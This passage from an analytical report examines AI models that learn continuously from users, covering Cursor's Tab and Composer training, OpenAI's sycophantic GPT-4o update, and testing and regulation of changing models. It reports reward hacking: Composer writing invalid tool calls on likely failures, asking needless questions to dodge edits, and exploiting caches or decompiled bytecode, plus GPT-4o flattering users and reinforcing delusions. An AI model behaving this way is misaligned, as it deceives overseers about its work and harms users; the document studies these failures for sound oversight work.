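A joint score can stay good while the split of work between person and machine changes. Madduri also varied a penalty on the size of the decoder's parameters. A higher penalty made the decoder amplify muscle signals less, and people partly compensated by working harder. Their tracking was no worse, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the extra effort. Some participants instead kept their effort the same and accepted a slower cursor.

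This could be useful as well as unfair. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), the engineer Sam Burden suggests designing rehabilitation devices that draw out muscle activity that people find hard to produce when told to.

Measuring how a person has changed is harder than measuring the joint score. Madduri fitted a linear model relating what people saw on the screen to their muscle signals, and tracked how the model changed over time. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) objects that these estimates describe the person and decoder together, because when the decoder changes, the cursor goes to different places and the person responds to different situations.

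For example, suppose someone's muscle signal always equals the cube of the cursor's distance from the target. If the distances are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 2.4. If a better decoder keeps the distances between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.6. The person then seems to respond much more gently, even though their rule hasn't changed. Waggoner's formal proof covers the opposite mistake, in which a person's rule changes and the estimate stays the same.

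Other evidence in the thesis suggests that people did learn. The second half of each session repeated the conditions of the first, and every trial began with an untrained decoder, yet people tracked the target better in the second half. To properly separate the person's learning from the decoder's, Waggoner recommends adding small random changes to the decoder and observing how people respond. Chatbot developers have the same problem when feedback shifts after an update, and randomly choosing which users get the update first would help.

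### What conversation lacks

In these experiments, the designers knew the goal. The house had a plan, and the cursor had a target that the decoder could treat as the person's intention. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that this kind of decoder adaptation may not be feasible when the user's goal is unclear. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job may have no settled goal for the chatbot to infer, and may form one during the conversation.

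Feedback was also fast and hard to fake. A person can see a cursor miss its target within a fraction of a second. Some brain interfaces don't need the person to report an error. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder that learned from the brain's automatic responses to errors and improved its accuracy by about 20% over six hours with ten people. Politeness doesn't affect these responses, as it did the feedback from shoppers who thanked Kongsilp's model when it failed, but they still depend on the person noticing the error. The results of advice about a job, by contrast, may take years to appear, and nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out.

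The tasks also stayed the same. Practice could change how people moved the cursor but not where the target was, whereas a conversation can change the person's goal. If a chatbot persuades Alice to stop caring about her diet, she and the chatbot will then agree perfectly, and the usual measures of a successful partnership will rise.

Each decoder served one person, so an engineer could in principle match how fast it adapted to how fast that person learned. A chatbot's shared weights serve millions of people who learn at different speeds, and a single update schedule can't suit them all. Adapting within a conversation, as AssistanceZero did within a game, avoids this problem because the shared weights don't have to change.

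Some uses of language models come closer to meeting these conditions. In coding, for example, tests check a program independently of its author's opinion and return results in seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training coding assistants in an assistance game where the goal is to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, so that the assistant is rewarded for finding a bug even if the user would never have noticed it. For other conversations, they suggest that a second language model judge whether the assistant completed the user's task, based on a written description of it. This would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the assistant could still learn to fool the judge, and someone would have to write down what the user wants before the conversation starts.

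## Reports from deployed products: Cursor and ChatGPT

Programmers usually find out soon whether code from an AI model works, so Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has some of the best conditions for learning continuously from users. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to confront a relative, however, may never learn whether the answer was good. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong partly because people liked its answers. Most of what outsiders know about both cases comes from the companies themselves.

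### Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

In Cursor, Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever they type a character or move the cursor, the model can show a suggestion, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains this model on users' choices. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of feedback without paying anyone for it.

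Sometimes it is best to suggest nothing, because the code gives too little indication of what the programmer will do next. One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a filter that computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

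Jackson and colleagues built the decision into the reward instead. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model gets the highest reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size, because otherwise a closing bracket would earn as much as a whole function.

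The training uses the policy gradient, a standard formula for the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code and $a$ is what the model suggests. The average is over suggestions from the current policy, so suggestions collected before an update no longer fit the formula. Cursor collects new ones by releasing the updated model to users and watching what they accept. Each step took 1.5 to 2 hours. This is online RLHF in the strict sense, though with longer gaps between updates than in a laboratory experiment.

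The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose users accepted 300 out of 1,000 suggestions from the old model. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 303. Programmers would get about as many useful suggestions as before but reject only 487 instead of 700. The improvement would come almost entirely from leaving out bad suggestions, which makes it easier for programmers to concentrate.

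Cursor compared two finished models, so the figures don't show how much the fast cycle contributed. A filter trained once on old logs might have removed many of the same suggestions.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is a model that works as an agent: it reads and edits files, runs commands and answers questions about the code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that such simulations can copy the programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. They therefore added training on real use, in a repeating cycle:

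1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond to the model's work. One cycle uses billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. It adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
5. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

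The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are still noisy and large batches are needed to see progress. They expect training on older data to make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The company tried the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users at the same time. The tests covered users who let Cursor choose a model for them.

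| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time the user waits) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and a general change in users' habits wouldn't explain them, because both groups used the product at the same time. But the effects on users' behaviour are small. Suppose 10% of conversations used to bring a dissatisfied follow-up. If the change is relative, the new rate would be 9.69%, or about three fewer per thousand conversations. Detecting a difference that small takes roughly 140,000 conversations in each group. Cursor has enough traffic for that, but it doesn't report the size of the test or a margin of error.

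The largest change was in latency, which is the least informative measure of preferences because a model can become faster by doing less. The figures also don't show that frequent updates were necessary. To show that, Cursor would have to compare this training with weekly rounds that used the same amount of training and the same kind of feedback.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

During this training, Composer found two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work.

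An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded the whole example if Composer wrote an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. If the model has a 30% chance of success, a valid attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Under this scoring, an invalid call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

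Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, a real attempt has a higher expected reward, however small its chance of success. Cursor deliberately left the same gap in Tab's reward, where showing nothing earns 0, because it wants Tab to show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. Composer's users, however, have asked for help and are waiting for it.

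In the other, subtler reward hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, and asking a question avoided that risk. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage it from asking too often, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't say what the new reward was.

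Laidlaw and colleagues expected models trained with ordinary RLHF to ask too few clarifying questions. Composer asked too many, because asking helped it avoid penalties. Whether a model asks too many or too few questions thus depends on details of the reward that have little to do with how often developers update the model.

### Can real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or turns them into rewards. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation just produces a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't, so every attempted hack in effect alerts the company to a flaw.

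This is plausible for the needless questions. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a question instead knows that the change hasn't happened. But the reward still favoured the questions, and the company found the problem by watching the editing rate. Users' annoyance helps only if it affects the reward or if somebody at the company looks for it.

Even that safeguard is missing when users don't notice a fault. Suppose Composer can write a web form in two ways. One has a security hole but accepts everything the programmer types while testing it. The other checks its input properly and occasionally rejects something the programmer expected to work. If 92% of the insecure forms and 88% of the secure ones are still in the code an hour later, a reward for lasting edits favours the insecure version. Someone might discover the hole a year later, or never. An edit may also survive because nobody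 has read it, which will happen more often as people give agents larger jobs.

Customers in Kongsilp's simulation gave misleading feedback for the same reason when they thanked the model for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled. Jackson and colleagues are right that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but the two hacks arose because it did not.

Cursor's own later work also suggests that simulated training is less vulnerable than the company implies. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes artificial tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it, with tests to check the result. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable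 form of a program, to reconstruct part of an outside library.

Cursor found these tricks with automated monitoring tools. Users might never have complained about them, since the resulting code could work. The tricks were a problem because Cursor wanted the model to learn to write the missing code.

### What Cursor has said since

Cursor used the five-hour cycle in addition to other training, and its accounts of later models concentrate on that other training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the model's progress to further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. On CursorBench, a test built from the company's own engineering work, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. The report's main text doesn't mention learning from live users. The gain on CursorBench can't be compared directly with the A/B results, but it suggests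 that simulation still produces most of the improvement.

Simulated training also uses data from more recent versions of the model than the live cycle can. After every training step, Cursor sends new weights to the machines that generate responses, and those machines can switch to them halfway through a response. The live cycle has to wait for programmers to react, and faster weight updates don't shorten that wait.

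Many of the rewards in the simulated sessions express the company's judgement rather than users' reactions. Composer 2 loses reward for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished, for example. It also pays a penalty for effort $x$, a weighted count of such things as tokens and tool calls:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants $k$ and $q$ shape the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first three units of effort subtract 2 points, but going from 15 units to 18 subtracts only about 0.7. The model therefore learns to finish easy requests quickly and to keep working on hard ones. The company chose this trade-off because extra effort annoys people more on a small job, though it could presumably have tried to learn the same trade-off from their complaints.

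For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. It also inserted short written hints where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools after a call to one that didn't exist. The model then learned to act as it would have with the hint. This closely resembles the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the hint comes from the developer rather than a user's reply. The announcement doesn't mention the live cycle either.

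Cursor trained its next model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and the model came out in July 2026. According to Cursor, the training data included trillions of tokens recording how users interact with code and software tools. Training on these stored records is a way to learn from users on a very large scale, but it doesn't require updating a model on reactions to its own work. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor had become Grok Build by the end of November. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continued after these changes.

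Longer tasks would make such a cycle harder to run. In March 2026, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to work in the background for hours. They expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished job. But if a job takes eight hours and a new version comes out every five, the company will have replaced the model that started the job before the user can judge the result.

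They also hoped to adapt Composer to particular organisations. A company with 100 programmers who each hold 20 conversations a day would need about 140 days to collect enough of them to detect the three-in-a-thousand improvement above. A specialised model would have to improve much more for anyone to notice in time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its update to users as a single version, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finishing the next day. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions.

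The April update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For each one, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines those that look good and evaluates the resulting model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things.

One of them was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already used several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each one affects what the model learns. Suppose there are just two:

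$$R = w_m r_m + w_u r_u$$

where $r_m$ is the main reward, $r_u$ is the reward from users' ratings, and the two weights add up to 1. Say that the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.25 points. With equal weights, it loses by 0.25.

Strong optimisation turns this small reversal into a large change in the model's behaviour. If both answers start out equally likely and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the candid answer 92% of the time with the first set of weights and 8% with the second. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own, but the example illustrates how a useful signal can make a model worse when it displaces a better one, and how several changes that are harmless separately can together reverse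 which answer it favours.

### Good results and uneasy testers

OpenAI says the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests checked for it. Its managers had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and they released the model.

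The A/B tests were a weaker check than they seem. They measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn better ratings, then took good ratings as evidence that it had improved. If people tend to reward flattery, as Cheng and colleagues later found, both the training and the tests will favour flattering answers.

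Averages from a small test can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 encourages a delusion. A test with 100,000 conversations would include about ten of them, too few to affect the average rating. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, about 50,000 of those conversations would encourage a delusion.

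Once everyone had the model, many people objected. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and of support for delusions and destructive ideas. Cursor's argument partly holds here too, because real users exposed the fault. But they did so mostly through public complaints, whereas the ratings in the A/B test had been favorable. The people who complained may also have been better placed to see the problem than those who enjoyed the praise.

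OpenAI monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation), which reduced the harm without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knows first-hand that it added the new reward, released the model despite some testers' doubts, and had no release test for sycophancy. It is less certain why the model became sycophantic. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI offers an "early assessment" that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

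OpenAI could have tested this by training the same model without the ratings, or with the old weights, and comparing the results, but it reports no such experiment. The evidence on memory is weaker still, because OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so in general.

OpenAI's first explanation was broader. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company as saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That fits the theory of final reward, but a longer horizon wouldn't necessarily have been safer, since people who come to depend on praise may keep rating it highly.

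The company said it would treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned to give testers' judgements more weight, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Nearly all of this concerns how OpenAI checks a model after training. In the first statement, OpenAI also promised to refine the training itself and to give users more ways to provide direct feedback. It didn't say in either statement whether it would keep using thumbs ratings as a reward or how much weight they would have, so outsiders know least about the remedy for the suspected cause.

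### How the buttons affect the feedback

Thumbs ratings also depend on the design of the page. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always invited complaints but asked for praise less often or in less detail. The researchers then had 24 eBay staff assess existing tools and watched 13 eBay users try a new one.

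The users had to imagine a problem with an answer and report it. Those who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily used the thumbs buttons. Some who imagined a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, passed over the buttons at first because they took them for a simple vote. They looked instead for a way to report the answer or contact customer support. A company that trains only on thumbs ratings could therefore miss some of the most important complaints.

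People also disagreed about what they were rating. When a feature produced text along with a list of products, some thought the thumbs below rated only the products, some thought they rated the text as well, and others thought they rated the whole feature. If the training system attaches every thumbs-down to the text, some of those ratings will penalize good text because the user disliked the products. Frik and colleagues also warn that labels such as "Helpful" or "Like" may draw people's attention to usefulness or appearance and away from faults such as bias.

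They recommend high-contrast thumbs directly below the answer, a label explaining what the rating is for, an optional list of reasons and a separate way to report a problem. With 13 users and imaginary problems, they could learn how such misunderstandings arise but not how common they are. They did not train a model on the results.

Cursor avoids many of these difficulties by recording what people do with the code. But a programmer can delete a good edit because their plan has changed, just as someone can give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they didn't want to hear.

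### Fast learning and fast correction

| | Tab | Composer 1.5 | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from users | Whether they accept a suggestion | How they respond to the model's work | Thumbs ratings, added to other rewards |
| Delay before the signal | Moments | Usually under an hour | Usually soon after reading |
| Time between versions | 1.5 to 2 hours | As little as five hours | Two to three months on average |
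| Faults users can easily see | A wrong prediction | Missing edits and code that fails at once | Obvious flattery and errors they can recognise |
| Faults they can easily miss | Subtle bugs | Security holes and later failures | Bad advice that they agree with |
| Speed of correction | Not reported | Not reported for either hack | About five days from first release to full rollback |

Users respond quickly in all three cases, so the delay before their first reaction doesn't explain why ChatGPT had the worst outcome. The more important difference is how well an early reaction predicts the eventual result. Code that runs is some evidence of good code, but an answer that feels supportive is much weaker evidence of good advice.

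The GPT-4o update was a batch release, built over weeks or months and delivered over two days. One round of training with a badly balanced reward was enough to cause the failure, without continuous updating. The case is therefore no evidence that periodic training is safer.

Smaller, more frequent updates might have let OpenAI see flattery increasing before it became severe. They could also have hidden the increase, since people noticed this change because it was sudden. Suppose OpenAI had released a new version every five hours, and each made another 0.1% of all answers sycophantic. Nobody would notice any single step, and each version would probably pass an A/B test against the one before it. After 30 days and 144 releases, about 14% more of ChatGPT's answers would be sycophantic.

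A company doesn't need to train often to undo a mistake quickly. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o by changing its instructions and restoring an earlier model, which a company that trained once a year could also do. Cursor's pipeline would let it release a repaired model within hours, but only after someone had found the fault. Cursor doesn't report how long Composer had been making broken tool calls or avoiding edits before anyone noticed.

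### What the companies leave out

Neither company has published enough for an outsider to check its results. Cursor doesn't give the full reward for Composer, the number of users in its tests, or the number of checkpoints that failed the tests before release. OpenAI gives no scores from its evaluations or A/B tests and no estimate of how many people received harmful answers.

The publicly reported cases are also a biased sample. Cursor chose to describe two hacks that it had already fixed, in a post about the success of its method. OpenAI explained an update that millions of people had seen go wrong. Such reports leave out faults that neither the company nor its users noticed, so readers can infer little about the total number of hacks from the two that Cursor published.

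The reports include no measurements of the users, which is their most serious omission for the study of co-adaptation. Programmers using Cursor might have learned to write clearer requests, or they might have stopped checking the model's edits. Either change could raise the share of edits that last. An A/B test removes the effect of changes common to both groups, but it doesn't identify those changes. As described, the training for Tab, Composer and GPT-4o only adapts the models to their users.

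OpenAI does mention one change in its users, who had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier. This use hadn't been a primary focus, but as AI and society "co-evolved", the company came to see that it needed great care. OpenAI gives no figures, and its account doesn't show whether earlier versions of ChatGPT encouraged people to confide in it by being agreeable or people brought their troubles to it for reasons of their own.

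## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

A safety evaluation describes the version of a model that the evaluators tested. If a developer releases a fixed version, its staff can spend weeks looking for faults, document what they find, compare it with the previous version and go back to that one if something goes wrong. Outside researchers can also repeat one another's tests.

If a full evaluation takes two weeks and a new version ships every five hours, about 67 newer versions could ship before the result is ready. If the evaluators then start on the latest version, another 67 will ship before their next result, so the version in use will always be between 67 and 134 releases ahead of the last one fully evaluated. Running several evaluations in parallel can keep the gap near 67, but the developer can only shrink it further by testing faster or releasing less often. Otherwise,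 the developer needs some reason to believe that a result still holds 67 versions later.

### Quick tests and gradual releases

The compromise that takes the least effort is a set of automatic tests that every version must pass, like those Cursor runs on each checkpoint. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines such tests with slower ones. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to run light evaluations at chosen trigger points, such as after a certain time or amount of training, and to investigate further if the results warrant it.

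Automatic tests work well for faults that people anticipate. Kongsilp's morning tests caught the collapse of simulated shopping assistants within a day. But Williams and colleagues' models did well on standard tests for sycophancy while encouraging the harmful habits of vulnerable users, and OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o didn't cover sycophancy at all. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Releasing a new version every five hours means testing 144 a month, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates will raise about seven false alarms a month. If staff make the test more lenient to avoid them, more real faults will get through.

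In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This can expose faults that nobody wrote a test for, but mostly common ones that appear quickly. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and somebody still has to recognise it. A five-hour cycle is also too short to reveal harm that takes weeks to develop. OpenAI saw no warning signs in its small user trial of the GPT-4o update.

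A model that learns from its users could also learn from its testers. The European Commission's code asks developers not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without permission, so a developer that trains a model on live conversations has to be able to identify which ones are test runs.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of 10,000 test questions, and each update raises that rate by 0.02 percentage points. Each update then adds two harmful answers, while chance alone would typically make two versions differ by about 20. A test that compares each version with the previous one will almost never detect the change. After 67 updates, the rate is 3.34%, two-thirds higher than at the start.

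Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one solves this problem. The gap would stand out after about 21 releases, or a little over four days. By the 67th release it is 134 harmful answers, about six times what chance would typically produce.

A reward that slightly favours flattery pushes every update in the same direction, so its effects accumulate. Random changes would partly cancel out, so a hundred steps in random directions typically move a score about as far as ten steps in one direction.

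The approved version can drift too. If each monthly update is allowed to raise the rate of harmful responses by one percentage point over the last approved version, the rate can rise by 12 points in a year. The developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on the rate, or a fixed older version to compare every update against.

Another option is to limit the KL divergence between the live model and the approved one, much as Xiong and colleagues limited divergence from the original model. But a model can become much more dangerous while staying within such a limit. Raising the probability of a dangerous answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100 can add as little as 0.04 nats for that prompt. If this happens with 2% of users, the average divergence rises by less than 0.001 nats. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries ended up 49 nats or more from their reference,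 so a limit loose enough for ordinary training could easily allow a model that gives dangerous answers to a small minority of users.

### Fixed points of comparison

Scores from different months are comparable only if the judge hasn't changed, which is why it helps to freeze it. A frozen judge works best if it isn't also used in training, where the model could learn to exploit it. Even then, it becomes less reliable as the model's responses change, so developers need to compare its judgments with people's from time to time. Before replacing it, they also need to run the old and new judges on the same responses.

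OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, which is good evidence for keeping earlier versions. Saved versions also help to trace a fault. If a fault appeared in one of a month's 144 releases and persisted, a developer can find that release in at most eight tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This is an advantage of small updates, because a fault in a large batch could come from any of its changes, or from several together. The search doesn't help with gradual drift, which has no single source.

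Developers can also repeat the full evaluation at set intervals. Under the European Commission's code, they send regulators an updated safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if, for example, the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. A model updated every five hours would go through nearly 900 versions in six months, and GPT-4o's flattery needed correcting within days, so evaluations this infrequent can only supplement quicker checks.

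The code also requires a full assessment before a developer releases a deliberate change that materially undermines its earlier case for the model's safety. That case concerned the version in the last report, so comparing each update only with the previous day's version would miss the rule's purpose. However, the code sets no number for "materially", so a developer could still argue that none of 900 small updates was material by itself. Developers must also leave a margin for improvements after the assessment and state in advance the conditions under which their safety case would stop holding. One such condition could be total drift beyond a set limit.

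### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act addresses learning after release most directly in its rules for high-risk systems. These systems include AI used for sensitive purposes, such as biometric identification and hiring, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing the system's later input, and to mitigate any feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such loops as one cause of a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

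For example, a hiring tool might favour men, recruiters might absorb its bias, and the tool might then learn from their decisions. Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggest that it is realistic to expect people to absorb bias in this way. But the provision concerns what returns to the system, so it would not address a tool that made recruiters more biased but never learned from them.

High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any "substantial modification". *Article 43*, on the European Commission's site, makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

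A provider could perhaps promise to retrain a system every night on a particular kind of data and release the new version only if its error rates stay within stated limits. A plan to let the system learn whatever users teach it would be much harder to describe as pre-determined.

Most of this is not yet in effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including those on feedback loops, to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover Article 43, but that article requires assessments against the postponed requirements, so it can have little effect until they apply.

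A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, covering quality management, had been published. Developers therefore have little official guidance on what "as far as possible" requires.

It is also unclear whether many small updates can together count as a significant change in a system's design. This matters for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, because they come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A system launched in 2027 that learns every night for years might therefore never come under them, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030 regardless.

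### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application to market a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency issued another version of this guidance in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

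For example, the maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it every three months on recordings from new hospitals. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in a fixed set of 5,000 recordings, and to do no worse than the original version for any age group. If a version failed, the old one would stay in use. Because each version is compared with the original, small losses couldn't accumulate unnoticed. The plan wouldn't cover using the software to predict strokes.

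*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's reminder that such guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

This approach suits devices whose makers can define correct answers in advance, as when cardiologists label heartbeats. But nobody can prepare a fixed set of correct answers for everyone who might ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner.

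### Which rules reach a general chatbot?

| Rules | Do they reach general chatbots? | Approach to learning after release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Only if the chatbot has a high-risk purpose | Reduce feedback loops; allow changes planned in advance | Main requirements start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes, through the most advanced models | Assess risks continuously | In force |
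| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer signs it | Quick tests, monitoring and periodic full assessments | Voluntary |
| FDA change control plans | Only if the product is a medical device | Allow changes the FDA has authorised in advance | Non-binding guidance |

The EU's general-purpose rules therefore matter most for products like ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The Commission treats all later training by the same company as part of the same model's life, so a developer that ships a version every five hours has continuing duties for one model rather than thousands of new models. The developer must assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key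 decisions.

These duties cover only risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or because of harm to, for example, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An update that encouraged delusions among hundreds of millions of users might qualify. A gradual change in how people write, or in what they consider a good answer, probably wouldn't, even though it would change the feedback used to train the next version.

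### The risks of waiting

Fixed versions also have a drawback, because a known fault can persist until the next release. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of 100,000, or 100 a day. If the developer knows how to fix the fault but the next release is 60 days away, 6,000 more harmful conversations will take place, compared with about 20 if the developer can release the fix in five hours.

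Restoring an older version won't help if that version has the same fault. An emergency release might help, but hurried fixes can introduce new faults, and a developer that releases in batches may have less practice at shipping small changes safely. The case for batches is therefore strongest when the developer can also make urgent repairs between them.

A developer could instead train continuously but release an approved version once a week. This would leave time for more thorough tests, but users would be reacting to a version up to a week older than the one in training. How much that delay matters would depend on the task and on how much the model changes in a week.

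### Measuring the users as well

All the tests described so far examine only the model, so they could show that a coding assistant makes as many mistakes as it did last year and miss that programmers now catch only half as many of them.

Monitoring people over time could detect whether a model's updates are making them worse at judging its work. For example, a developer could keep a random group of users on the approved version for three months while everyone else received the updates. Both groups would review the same pieces of code, some with known bugs, at the start and the end. If the group with the updates became worse at finding the bugs, its growing acceptance of the model's edits would be poor evidence that the edits had improved. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points when about half of people find a bug, the developer would need roughly 1,600 people in each group.

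This design measures the effect of the updates but not of the assistant itself, since both groups use one. To measure the assistant's effect, the researchers would need some people to start later or pause their use for a while. They would also need consent and a way to keep in touch with people who stop using the product, because those who remain may be the most satisfied or the most dependent.

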